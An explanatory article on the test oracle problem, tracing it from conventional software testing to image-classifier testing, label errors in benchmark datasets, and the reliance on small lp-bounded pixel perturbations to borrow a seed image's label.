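# The test oracle problem for neural networks and the reliance on ℓp-bounded pixel perturbations

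## What a test oracle is

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that determines whether a program's output is acceptable for a given input. The oracle problem is the difficulty of determining the correct output for a test input. This long-standing problem is acute for neural networks that classify images, because people build them to label images that nobody has labelled. Most published tools that generate test images for these networks avoid the problem by changing the pixels of a labelled image so slightly that its label should still be correct.

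A test has an input, an output that the program produces from it, and a verdict on that output. The oracle supplies the verdict. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the running example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. Running the function on 1900 and getting "false" takes almost no effort, but to call that output right, the tester must know from some other source that 1900 was not a leap year. Anyone can look up the leap-year rule, but for most programs the right answers are not available in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

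Testers call the program they are checking the system under test. An input that produces a wrong output is a failure, and the defect that causes a group of related failures is a fault. If the leap-year function lacks the exception for century years, then 1800, 1900 and 2100 are failures, and the missing exception is the fault.

### Howden's term and Weyuker's objection

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 694 publications on the subject. In a 1981 definition quoted by Michael Bolton on the site DevelopSense, Howden wrote that testing requires an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". By his definition, this mechanism may be a table, values worked out by hand, simulation results, or an informal description of what the program should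 do.

Much of the theory of testing assumed that the tester had an oracle. Elaine Weyuker called this the "oracle assumption" and criticized it in papers published in 1980 and 1982. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* quotes her 1980 paper, which said it is unusual for an oracle "to be pragmatically attainable or even to exist". According to Kaner, few practitioners noticed until Doug Hoffman gave a conference talk on the same problem in 1998.

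Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, complain that decades of theory dealt with the choice of inputs and left the oracle implicit. They point to two influential studies of how far one can shrink a set of tests. The studies reached conflicting conclusions and left out details such as which oracle the experimenters had used, so a reader cannot tell whether the conflict comes from the tests or from the oracle used to judge them. Staats and colleagues conclude that one can meaningfully compare two ways of choosing tests only if the oracle stays the same.

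### Sound and complete oracles

Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function from test activities to true or false. A test activity is anything the tester does to the system or observes about it. It is usually feeding in an input or reading the output, but it can also be measuring running time or power consumption. Because the function is partial, it can be undefined for some test activities. For example, a table with entries for 2024, 2000 and 1900 is an oracle for the leap-year function even though it has no entry for 2023.

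The ground truth is the ideal case, an oracle that has a verdict on every test activity and is always right. Outside trivial examples nobody possesses it. It is useful all the same, because it gives a standard for the oracles people do have. Write *G* for the ground truth, *D* for some actual oracle and *a* for a test activity:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: it accepts only correct behaviour.
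- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: it accepts all correct behaviour.

An oracle can trivially be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything, but such an oracle is useless.

More realistic oracles lack soundness or completeness. Suppose a tester checks the leap-year function only by requiring that any year it reports as a leap year be divisible by 4. This oracle never rejects a correct answer, so it is complete, but it accepts the wrong answer "true" for 1900, so it is unsound. Staats and colleagues give an example of an incomplete oracle. It requires exactly 1⅓ and so rejects a program's output of 1.3334, even though that is accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

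The practical cost differs. An unsound oracle leads to what Kaner calls a miss, where the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong. An incomplete one leads to a false alarm. Staats and colleagues observe that testers mostly aim for completeness and rarely achieve soundness, because an oracle typically looks at some of what the program does and ignores the rest. Kaner's illustration is a program that adds 2 and 2, gets 4, and takes ten hours over it. (Kaner and Hoffman call such an oracle "incomplete", meaning that it does not check everything. In the vocabulary of Barr and colleagues the defect is a lack of soundness, and that is the vocabulary used from here on.)

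Some oracles return the probability that a behaviour is acceptable instead of a yes or no. Barr and colleagues call such an oracle sound if the behaviour is correct whenever the oracle gives it a probability clearly above one half. This margin lets a tester become as confident as they like by consulting the oracle repeatedly.

Not everyone accepts the idea of a ground truth. Bolton argues that an output is correct only relative to some model or theory, and that correctness may not be what the user needs. For example, a calculator may compute the right answer but display it in white on a white background, where the user can't read it. Bolton and James Bach prefer to define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) mentions a harder case from Meta, where engineers simulate communities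 of users and the right behaviour towards one user may contradict the right behaviour towards another. Barr and colleagues write that one may treat a human judge as correct by definition, which makes correctness a subjective assessment. That seems a strained way to talk about a sine function, but much less so about whether a photograph shows a cat.

### Programs that nobody can check fully

Weyuker's 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if a tester could determine the correct output in theory but would find it too difficult in practice.

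She describes three classes of such programs. Some are written to find an answer that nobody knows. Others produce so much output that no one can verify all of it. In the third class, the tester has misunderstood the task and compares the output with the specification of a different problem. The tester therefore has an oracle for the wrong problem and doesn't notice that the right one is missing. A neural network that labels new photographs belongs to the first class.

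"Non-testable" sounds more hopeless than Weyuker meant it to. A tester can often see that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. Her example is a program that computes sines. Suppose it returns some value for sin 42°, and the tester has no table to look it up in. The tester does know that sin 30° = 0.5 and that sin 45° ≈ 0.7071. Between 0° and 90° the sine increases, so sin 42° must be less than 0.7071. In the same range the curve is concave, which means that it lies above any straight line joining two of its points. The line from 30° to 45° reaches, at 42°,

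0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) ≈ 0.6657.

So sin 42° lies between 0.6657 and 0.7071 (it is about 0.6691). If the program returns 0.5 or 0.9, the tester can report a failure. If it returns 0.68, the result is also wrong, but the check does not detect the error.

This is a partial oracle, meaning that it can reject some wrong outputs without supplying the right one. The sine check is complete because it never rejects a correct value, but unsound because it accepts the wrong value 0.68. It is still strong, since its interval rules out about 98% of the possible range of −1 to 1. A partial oracle's value depends on which wrong answers the program tends to give. A program that treated degrees as radians would return about −0.917 for 42 and fail immediately, whereas one with a small rounding fault could pass every time.

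### Where the verdict comes from

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by the source of their information. Of the 694 publications, 317 concern specified oracles, 245 derived oracles and 76 implicit oracles. The remaining 56 cover what to do when there is no automatic oracle.

A specified oracle is based on a formal description of what the program should do. The description may cover the whole program or be a single assertion, which is a condition that the program must satisfy at a given point. For example, an assertion might require that any year reported as a leap year be divisible by 4. The main problem is that full formal specifications seldom exist, and those that do are often so abstract that comparing them with the program's concrete output takes separate work.

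An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the program's purpose. If the program crashes or writes outside the memory it has reserved, something has almost certainly gone wrong. Fuzzing tools use this oracle: they feed a program large numbers of random inputs and check for such failures. Fuzzing takes little effort and finds many security holes, but it misses errors where the program runs normally and returns the wrong number.

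Derived oracles draw on other things the tester has, such as documentation, records of earlier runs, or an older version of the program. An older version is especially convenient because the tester can run both versions and report any difference. Harman and colleagues warn that this convenience has led researchers and companies into what they call the "Regression Only Trap". If every test has to pass on the current version, no test can reveal a fault already in it. Tools that infer rules from a program's past behaviour have a related weakness, because some of the inferred rules are wrong and people are poor at spotting them. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which testers misjudged half of the incorrect rules that one such tool, Daikon, had inferred from a set of Java programs.

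When no other oracle is available, a person has to judge the output. This takes a lot of effort, so much of the research on human oracles tries to reduce it by giving the person fewer tests or tests that are easier to understand. Generators of text inputs tend to produce gibberish, and when one group of researchers made the generated strings more like natural language, people judged the results faster and made fewer mistakes. Another group paid online workers to do the judging. This was feasible, but the researchers had trouble explaining the task clearly enough for the workers to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

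Mughal and Bilal updated this classification for oracles that involve large language models by asking what a tester would cite to defend a verdict. Most of the answers match the older classes: a specification, another implementation, an earlier version, a crash, or a person. The model's own knowledge has no counterpart in the 2015 survey, and there is no document or program behind it that anyone could inspect. They rank the sources by how well a verdict can be defended. They call this ranking a conceptual claim because they did not measure error rates.

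### Pseudo-oracles and metamorphic relations

Two kinds of derived oracle need more explanation, because they work even for programs that Weyuker would call non-testable.

A pseudo-oracle is an independently written program for the same task. Martin Davis and Weyuker proposed the idea in 1981. The tester gives both programs the same input and compares their outputs. Suppose two teams each write a leap-year function, and one team forgets that years divisible by 400 are leap years. The functions then disagree about 2000, and the tester learns that at least one of them is wrong, though not which. If both teams instead forget that most century years are not leap years, both functions wrongly return "true" for 1900 and the test passes.

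A pseudo-oracle's reliability depends on how independent it is of the system under test. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference program highest, comparison among existing programs next, and agreement among several programs written by the same language model lowest. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems use a related method, N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program side by side and takes the most common output, but this also fails when the versions share mistakes.

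A metamorphic relation is a known relation between the correct outputs for two or more inputs. A tester can check it using only one program and without knowing any of those outputs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, arrived at the idea by asking what use remained in tests that a program had already passed. Testers usually set such tests aside, but Chen and colleagues used them to create new ones.

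One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*, so the tester can swap the two ends, run the program again and compare the results. Chen and colleagues tried this on a program with a deliberate fault. Whenever it found another way to reach a point, it replaced the recorded distance with the new one, even if the new one was longer. For the distance from *c* to *a* in a small network, it returned 34, by way of *d* and *b*, which looks plausible on its own. They checked whether the distance from *a* to *c* was the same, and whether the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* added up to 34, as they should if the shortest route passes through *b*.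 Together these tests exposed the fault. Such tests tend to work because a faulty search usually goes wrong in a different way when it starts from a different place.

A program can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. Because *e*ᵃ × *e*⁻ᵃ = 1, a program's results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1. A program that computed 2ˣ by mistake would also satisfy this relation for every input, so the check, like the sine interval, is complete but unsound.

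It is complete, however, only if the relation is true, and the tester can get the relation wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that the rule about swapping the two ends fails in a network with one-way links. The distance from *x* to *y* may correctly differ from the distance from *y* to *x* in such a network, so a tester who applied the rule would report faults in a program that had none. Somebody has to establish that the relation holds before the test means anything. People mostly do so by hand, from their knowledge of the problem, and Barr and colleagues consider automating that step the biggest challenge in the field.

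The relations need not be numerical or exact. Researchers have tested search engines by checking that the results of related queries are consistent. For programs whose output varies from run to run, including some classifiers, they have compared outputs statistically instead of requiring equality.

### Images, labels and held-out data

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed set, for instance one of the ten digits. It receives the image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high becomes 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so 32 by 32 pixels make 3,072. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, which is what makes it possible to speak of the distance between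 two images. Programmers commonly rescale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. With *n* numbers per image and *K* labels, a classifier is then a function

*f* : [0, 1]ⁿ → {1, …, *K*}.

A neural network classifier typically computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Unless its designers add a way to decline, it returns one of the *K* labels for any input of *n* numbers, so a digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe still returns a digit.

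The network gets its behaviour from examples. Developers collect images, obtain a label for each, usually from people, and divide the collection in two. They use one part, the training set, to adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs largely match the labels. The other part, the test set, is held out and used afterwards to measure accuracy, the share of images for which the network returns the given label. Developers separate the two because a network can do very well on images it has already fitted and badly on new ones.

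In Barr and colleagues' terms, a held-out test set is a partial function, like the table of leap years. It has a label for every image in the set and for no others. The number of possible greyscale images with 28 by 28 pixels and 256 levels of brightness has 1,889 digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise, but 10,000 labelled images cover very little even of the recognisable ones. A test generator that produces a new image therefore has to get the label from somewhere else.

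## Why the correct output is hard to know for a neural network

Missing labels would be easiest to get from a written rule, like the one for leap years, but nobody has one for photographs. People recognise a cat at a glance but can't say which lists of pixel values show one, so engineers train a network on examples instead of writing the program by hand. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) expresses this using an oracle *O* that gives every image its correct label and a network *f* that approximates *O*. If the developers had *O*, they would not need to train *f*.

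Weyuker's class of programs written to find an answer that nobody knows includes, for example, a program that computes a constant to more decimal places than anyone has before. An image classifier fits only loosely into this class, because when it labels a new photograph as a cat, nearly anyone can check the label by looking at the photograph. The tester has no rule for the correct label, and therefore no specified oracle, but can still ask people.

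### The cost of asking people

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) paid people to label the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. They recruited 2,571 workers through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people did small tasks for pay. Each worker labelled 200 images for $1.50 and took 15 minutes on average, which comes to $0.0075 and 4.5 seconds per label.

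Amazon's own minimum was a little higher. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, a price list from the company's cloud-computing business, puts the lowest payment for classifying one image at $0.012. A worked example in AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* has three people check each item and adds a service fee of $0.03 for each of the first 100,000 items and $0.02 for each one after that. At these rates, labels for a million generated images would cost

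3 × 1,000,000 × $0.012 + 100,000 × $0.03 + 900,000 × $0.02 = $57,000.

At 4.5 seconds per label, the work would take 3,750 hours, or nearly two years for one person working full time.

A large company could easily pay for the labels once, but it would have to pay again each time its developers retrained the network and reran the test generator. Many generators search for images that one particular network gets wrong, so a retrained network leads to new images that need labels. The search also passes through many intermediate images before it reaches a failure. The network's answer has to be checked on each of them, and asking three people every time would be too slow.

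The prices are now historical because Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for Mechanical Turk (Abdullahi, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026). Testers can use a model as the labeller instead, but then they need a reason to trust it.

Labels are also cheap only if non-experts can supply them. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers commonly use to test networks on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks almost identical to the sidewinder to a non-expert. The team could confirm that it showed a sidewinder only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They could not have checked a generated picture this way, because it has no photographer.

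### Images outside the task

A conventional function can have a precondition, which is a requirement that its input must meet, and reject any input that violates it. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square root function. Its precondition is that the number is not negative, so it reports an error when given −4. An image classifier's only precondition is that the image has the right dimensions, so an animal classifier names an animal even when given a picture of a car.

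This is worse for the tester than an unknown label, because no label in the set would be right. Dunn and colleagues define *O* for every possible array of pixel values, but *O* has no correct value for the car or for meaningless noise. A tester therefore has to specify which images are valid inputs before judging answers right or wrong.

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task's set. An image of a car is invalid for an animal classifier but would be valid for a vehicle classifier. They distinguish validity from realism, which is whether the image looks like something from the real world. They give the example of a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people still recognise as an animal. An altered image preserves the label if it has the same correct label as its seed, the labelled image from which the generator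 started.

Suppose the seed is a photograph of a dog, and a generator alters it in four different ways to test the animal classifier:

| Altered image | Realistic | Valid | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dog in slightly brighter light | yes | yes | yes |
| The same dog with bright green fur | no | yes | yes |
| A convincing cat | yes | yes | no |
| A convincing car | yes | no | no |

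If the network labels the green dog a cat, it has made a real mistake. If it labels the convincing cat a cat, it is right, but a generator whose expected label is still "dog" will report a failure. For the car, the generator will accept only "dog", which is also wrong. Riccio and Tonella found real cases like the cat. In one, a generator called Sinvad altered a picture of a house number 5 until people read it as a 1. A validity check would not have caught this, because a 1 is a valid digit.

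Whether test images need to be realistic depends on the purpose of the test. Dunn and colleagues argue that an image needs only to be recognisable. If a network recognises an unrealistic palace, but changes its answer to "castle" when clouds are added to the sky, it is relying on the wrong features. Riccio and Tonella focus more on the inputs a network will receive in use. They point out that working cameras rarely produce the corruptions that pixel-changing generators add, and conclude that such images suit security testing better than functional testing.

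Researchers have tried to supply the missing precondition with a second network. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators of this kind, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each contains a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. This network is trained on the classifier's own training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects an image if the rebuilt version matches the original too poorly.

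The validators' results matched people's judgments 78% of the time. Many of the mismatches arose because the validators measure how much an image resembles the training data, and an image can be valid without resembling it. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, every digit has a black background. One generator, DeepXplore, often lightened the background, and the validators rejected nearly two thirds of its images even though people could still read the digits. On ImageNet, whose photographs are much more varied, the validators accepted every generated image, including some that people saw as a meaningless patchwork.

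Ordinary test sets contain invalid images too. Volkov and colleagues found that 1,886 of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs, or 3.8%, show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. An earlier relabelling of 625 of the categories, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), found a share of about 5%. Sometimes the developers' own software makes an image invalid. In an example from Liem and Panichella's *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (2020), the standard crop applied before an image reaches the network removes the kneepad from an ImageNet photograph and leaves a white patch.

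### Disagreement and label errors

People may disagree about an image's label even when the image clearly belongs to the task. To measure this, Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements on the CIFAR-10 images, about 51 for each. People disagreed little on most images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses their data to give each image a score that rises as people's judgements move away from the original label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1.

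This figure doesn't apply to photographs in general. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small and blurred that people would disagree about some of them. They write that people make few errors on sharp photographs with categories that don't overlap.

Generated images can be much harder to judge. Riccio and Tonella showed each of theirs to two people, who either picked a label or said that the image did not belong to the task. The two agreed on whether the image was valid in 93% to 99% of cases for handwritten digits, depending on the generator, but in only 68% to 76% for house numbers. Riccio and Tonella reasonably excluded the images whose validity was disputed, but these made up about a quarter to a third of the generated house numbers.

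Standard test sets also contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for them in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used an algorithm to flag examples whose labels looked doubtful given a trained model's predictions, then showed flagged examples to five workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it. In the largest dataset, which has some 50 million drawings, the algorithm flagged 6.8 million, and the researchers could afford to have people check only 2,500 of them.

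"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten test sets. The rate is 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for ImageNet. These are lower bounds, since nobody checked the examples its error-detection algorithm did not flag.

In ImageNet, a majority of the workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 of the 2,916 errors, so those labels can be corrected. For the other 1,488, the workers did not agree on a single replacement. They either saw both the original label and the algorithm's suggestion in the picture (597), saw neither (293), or reached no majority (598). In CIFAR-10, only 18 of the 54 errors had an agreed correction.

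Volkov and colleagues went through the whole ImageNet test collection with seven trained annotators. They allowed an image to have several labels, or none:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One label, the same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One label, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several labels, not including the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
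| No label from the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is therefore wrong for about 12% of the images, twice the earlier estimate. The third row is a larger problem for an oracle. The output "computer keyboard" is correct for a picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, but it counts as a failure under the original labels if the person who collected the picture was searching for mice.

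The share of images with several labels depends partly on the instructions given to annotators. It was between 11.0% and 21.6% in earlier relabellings, compared with 33.3% in the one by Volkov and colleagues. They first asked for every object in the picture, but annotators began zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. They also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Such questions kept arising, and they conclude that nobody can label a collection of this size properly in one pass. Their own labels are also limited because the annotators were not wildlife experts and could see models' suggestions while they worked.

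The choice of labels changes which answers count as failures. When images with no valid label were excluded, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.5% of the photographs by the original labels and 77.6% by the new ones, so about a fifth of its apparent failures disappeared. Some of that gain comes from more lenient scoring, in which any of an image's labels counts as correct. But EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, was scored the same way and gained only 0.05 percentage points.

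### The dataset as the oracle

Liem and Panichella write that "one could argue there is no oracle problem" while developers are training and evaluating a network on a labelled dataset, because the dataset defines the right answer for every image in it. Developers can write a conventional program before deciding what counts as a correct output, but they need labelled examples to train a classifier.

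This is correct if the question is whether the network reproduces the dataset's labels. Liem and Panichella do not claim that the labels are true, and most of their paper is a search for ones that aren't. They ran four well-known networks on the 50,000 ImageNet photographs and picked out the 2,269 for which none of the four had the dataset's label among its five most probable answers. To sort these cases, they measured how undecided each network was by its Shannon entropy,

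*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the network gives to label *i*. If it gives all the probability to one label, *H* is 0. If it divides the probability equally among four labels, *H* is 2.

High entropy in all four networks suggests that the picture has no clear subject, as with the cropped kneepad. Low entropy and agreement among the networks suggest that something other than the labelled object dominates the picture. One photograph is labelled "bucket" in the dataset, but all four networks classified it as "baseball" with full confidence, and the baseball is more prominent. Other conflicts arise from ImageNet's categories, such as "laptop" and "notebook", which are separate categories for the same thing and which the networks confused 114 times.

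In effect, Liem and Panichella used the networks as pseudo-oracles for the labels. The four networks are far from independent because they were trained on the same images and received the same crops. A person can use their agreement to choose which labels to check, but still has to judge whether each label is wrong.

Shared mistakes are another reason to doubt that a dataset's labels are always correct. The same process usually produces the training and test labels, so a network can learn the labellers' habits, including their errors, and score well by repeating them. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images whose labels they could correct, larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller networks did and matched the corrected labels less often. A tester who treats the dataset's labels as correct would count this as an improvement.

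Liem and Panichella limit the argument to the dataset. On unseen data, they write, the oracle problem "re-emerges", and it may be harder to say what is correct than in conventional software. This exception covers most of what matters in practice, because people train classifiers to use them on unseen images, and test generators produce only unseen images. A tester can use held-out labels to estimate the error rate on new images. A network that is wrong on 5% of a held-out set will probably be wrong on about 5% of further images from the same source. But the tester does not learn which ones, and the estimate does not apply to images from elsewhere.

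### Failures and faults

Dunn and colleagues define a failing test as an image *x* for which the network's most probable label differs from *O*(*x*). Such a failure concerns one image, but the tester usually wants to find the fault behind it. In the leap-year function, a programmer can point to the line where the missing exception for century years belongs.

A trained network's behaviour comes from a very large number of parameters that training adjusted together, not from individual lines of code, and a single parameter need not mean anything to a person. Dunn and colleagues write that this makes it difficult to say what a fault in a network is, or to attribute it to one cause.

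They got around the difficulty by planting faults. In one case they collected photographs of palaces and castles and labelled each one "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, whatever the building. They trained a network on these photographs, then tested it on two small sets of new photographs. In one set the sky matched the label as it had in training, and in the other the match was reversed. A network that had learned the fault should do well on the first set and badly on the second, and the planted faults passed this check.

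Even so, Dunn and colleagues could not be sure what the networks had learned. They suspect that some networks relied on a different feature that happened to occur alongside the intended one.

When nobody planted the fault, the tester doesn't know what to look for. If a network labels a palace under a cloudy sky as a castle, the cause may be the clouds, the dim light or the shape of a tower. To find out, the tester has to vary these one at a time in further images, and needs a correct label for each image. The cause may also be something nobody would think to vary. Dunn and colleagues point out that a network can tell lions from sunflowers by fur texture without having anything that corresponds to a leg, and that in principle it could use the green value of the 63,099th pixel.

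A more practical approach is to ask whether the same repair would fix two failures. Dunn and colleagues use this idea when they compare the faults that different test generators find. It is harder to apply to a network than to a program, because the usual repair is more training. Adding the century exception to the leap-year function changes its answers only for century years, but more training can change parameters throughout a network and so change its answers on images unrelated to the original failure.

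## Borrowing the label of a nearby image

Most test generators make a small change, called a perturbation, to a labelled image, called the seed, and keep the seed's label as the expected answer for the new image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the same method for training networks on altered images. Such training uses "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" instead of a person who labels each new image.

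Suppose the seed is a photograph labelled "cat". The generator makes some pixels slightly lighter and others slightly darker, the network answers "dog", and the generator reports a failure. The argument behind that report is:

1. The seed's label is correct, so the photograph shows a cat.
2. Every perturbation that the generator may make preserves the label, so the altered photograph also shows a cat.
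3. The network labels the altered photograph "dog".
4. Therefore the network is wrong about the altered photograph.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a reported failure can be false only if a premise is false. The tester can check the network's answer by running it. The seed's label comes from the dataset and is more reliable in MNIST and CIFAR-10 than in ImageNet. If the seed has several correct labels, the network may switch from one to another without making a mistake.

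Label preservation is harder to check because nobody looks at the altered photograph. Testers choose a limit on the size of the perturbation and assume that people would give the seed's label to every image within that limit. The assumption is safe for a small enough limit but eventually becomes false as the limit grows.

### Three formal versions

Dunn and colleagues wrote the argument in a form that covers any kind of change to an image. A perturbation function *t* takes an image *x* and a setting *p* and returns an altered image *t*(*x*, *p*). For example, *t* might brighten the image by the amount *p*. A similarity constraint *d* says which settings the generator may use. By definition, *d* must satisfy the following for every image *x*, where *O* is the oracle that gives each image its correct label:

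if *d*(*p*) is true, then *O*(*t*(*x*, *p*)) = *O*(*x*).

Given a seed *x* with a known label *O*(*x*), the tester searches for a setting *p* for which *d*(*p*) is true and the network's answer for *t*(*x*, *p*) differs from *O*(*x*). Any such *t*(*x*, *p*) is a failure. No person has to label anything during the search.

This result follows from the definition of *d*, which already requires the label to be preserved, but a given limit may not meet that definition. For pixel changes, *p* is a list of numbers as long as the image, *t*(*x*, *p*) is *x* + *p*, and *d*(*p*) is true if the size of *p* is at most a limit ε (epsilon). People choose ε by hand so that the change is nearly invisible. No theorem shows that the label stays the same, and Dunn and colleagues write that testers "simply assume" it does.

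Two earlier papers proposed similar rules. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, start from the ideal that a network should agree with a person of perfect perception on every input. Since there are too many inputs and human labels are expensive, they offer a "pragmatic compromise" in which an image *x*′ passes if it is close to some correctly labelled image *x* and the network gives both the same answer. Ideally people would judge closeness, but in practice two images count as close if the distance between them is within a limit *b*. They say the right value of *b* depends on the problem.

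*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) splits this rule into two steps for its test generator, DeepConcolic. The generator first checks whether a new image lies within distance *b* of some labelled image, and calls it valid if so. (Riccio and Tonella use "valid" differently, for images that a person can confidently label.) The oracle then finds the nearest labelled image and passes the new one if the network gives both the same answer. If an image is farther than *b* from every labelled image, DeepConcolic discards it without a verdict, whereas under the one-step rule it can never pass, even if the network labels it correctly.

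Both of these rules compare the network's answer for the altered image with its answer for the seed, whereas Dunn and colleagues compare it with the seed's label. Suppose that the seed and the altered image both show a cat:

| Answer for the seed | Answer for the altered image | Verdict using the seed's label | Verdict using the answer for the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | pass | pass |
| cat | dog | failure | failure |
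| dog | cat | pass | failure |
| dog | dog | failure | pass |

The two methods give different results only when the network mislabels the seed. This seldom matters because generators usually start from seeds that the network labels correctly.

### The rule as a metamorphic relation

Comparing one answer with another, without knowing whether either is right, is metamorphic testing. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, call the input that the tester begins with the source input and the one derived from it the follow-up input. Here the seed is the source input and the altered image is the follow-up. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing programs that learn by trial and error, writes a metamorphic relation as an implication from the inputs to the outputs. In that form, the rule for images is:

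if the distance between *x* and *x*′ is at most ε, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′).

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat perturbations such as blur, brightness and zoom as metamorphic relations. They still use the images' labels, because their robustness score is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly after a given combination of changes.

A tester who relies only on the relation needs no labels, so any photograph can be a seed. If the network gives different answers for a photograph and a nearly identical copy, and both show the same thing, at least one answer is wrong, though the tester doesn't know which. With a correct label for the seed, the tester can tell which answers are wrong and can also detect when the network makes the same mistake on both images.

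The relation is weaker than many of those used for conventional programs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two of the equations leaves the solution unchanged, and algebra guarantees this for every system. With images, the tester also changes the input and expects the same output, but this rule can't be true for all images. A photograph of a cat can be turned into a photograph of a dog through a series of changes, each smaller than ε. If any two images within ε of each other had the same label, every image in the series would have the same label, including the photographs of the cat and the dog.

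So no fixed ε, however small, strictly meets Dunn and colleagues' definition of a similarity constraint, because that definition covers every image. The rule can hold only for chosen seeds, such as photographs that clearly show a cat. The generator must also measure each distance from the original seed. *Gimitest* describes applying a transformation repeatedly to get a sequence of test cases. This is fine for swapping equations, but a generator that kept altering its own output could drift from the cat to the dog.

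An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately alters to make a network answer wrongly. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) write that most earlier definitions asked only for an image close to the original that the network labels differently. They added the condition that a human oracle gives both images the same label, since otherwise the network might be right to change its answer. They write that earlier researchers had implicitly assumed that the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, which roughly means that small enough changes to an image don't change the oracle's label, except at the boundaries between categories.

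Under ordinary continuity, each image away from a boundary keeps its label within some distance, but that distance can vary from image to image. A generator with a fixed ε relies on one distance preserving the labels of all its seeds. Wang and colleagues also argue that closeness should depend on the features people use to tell categories apart. People ignore the background when deciding whether a drawing shows a 0, but a distance computed from pixel values counts the background as much as the digit.

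### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is a list of *n* numbers, one for the change to each pixel value. An ℓp norm turns this list into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

Test generators use four versions:

- ℓ0 is the number of values that changed. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, and a pixel counts once even if all three of its colours changed.
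- ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

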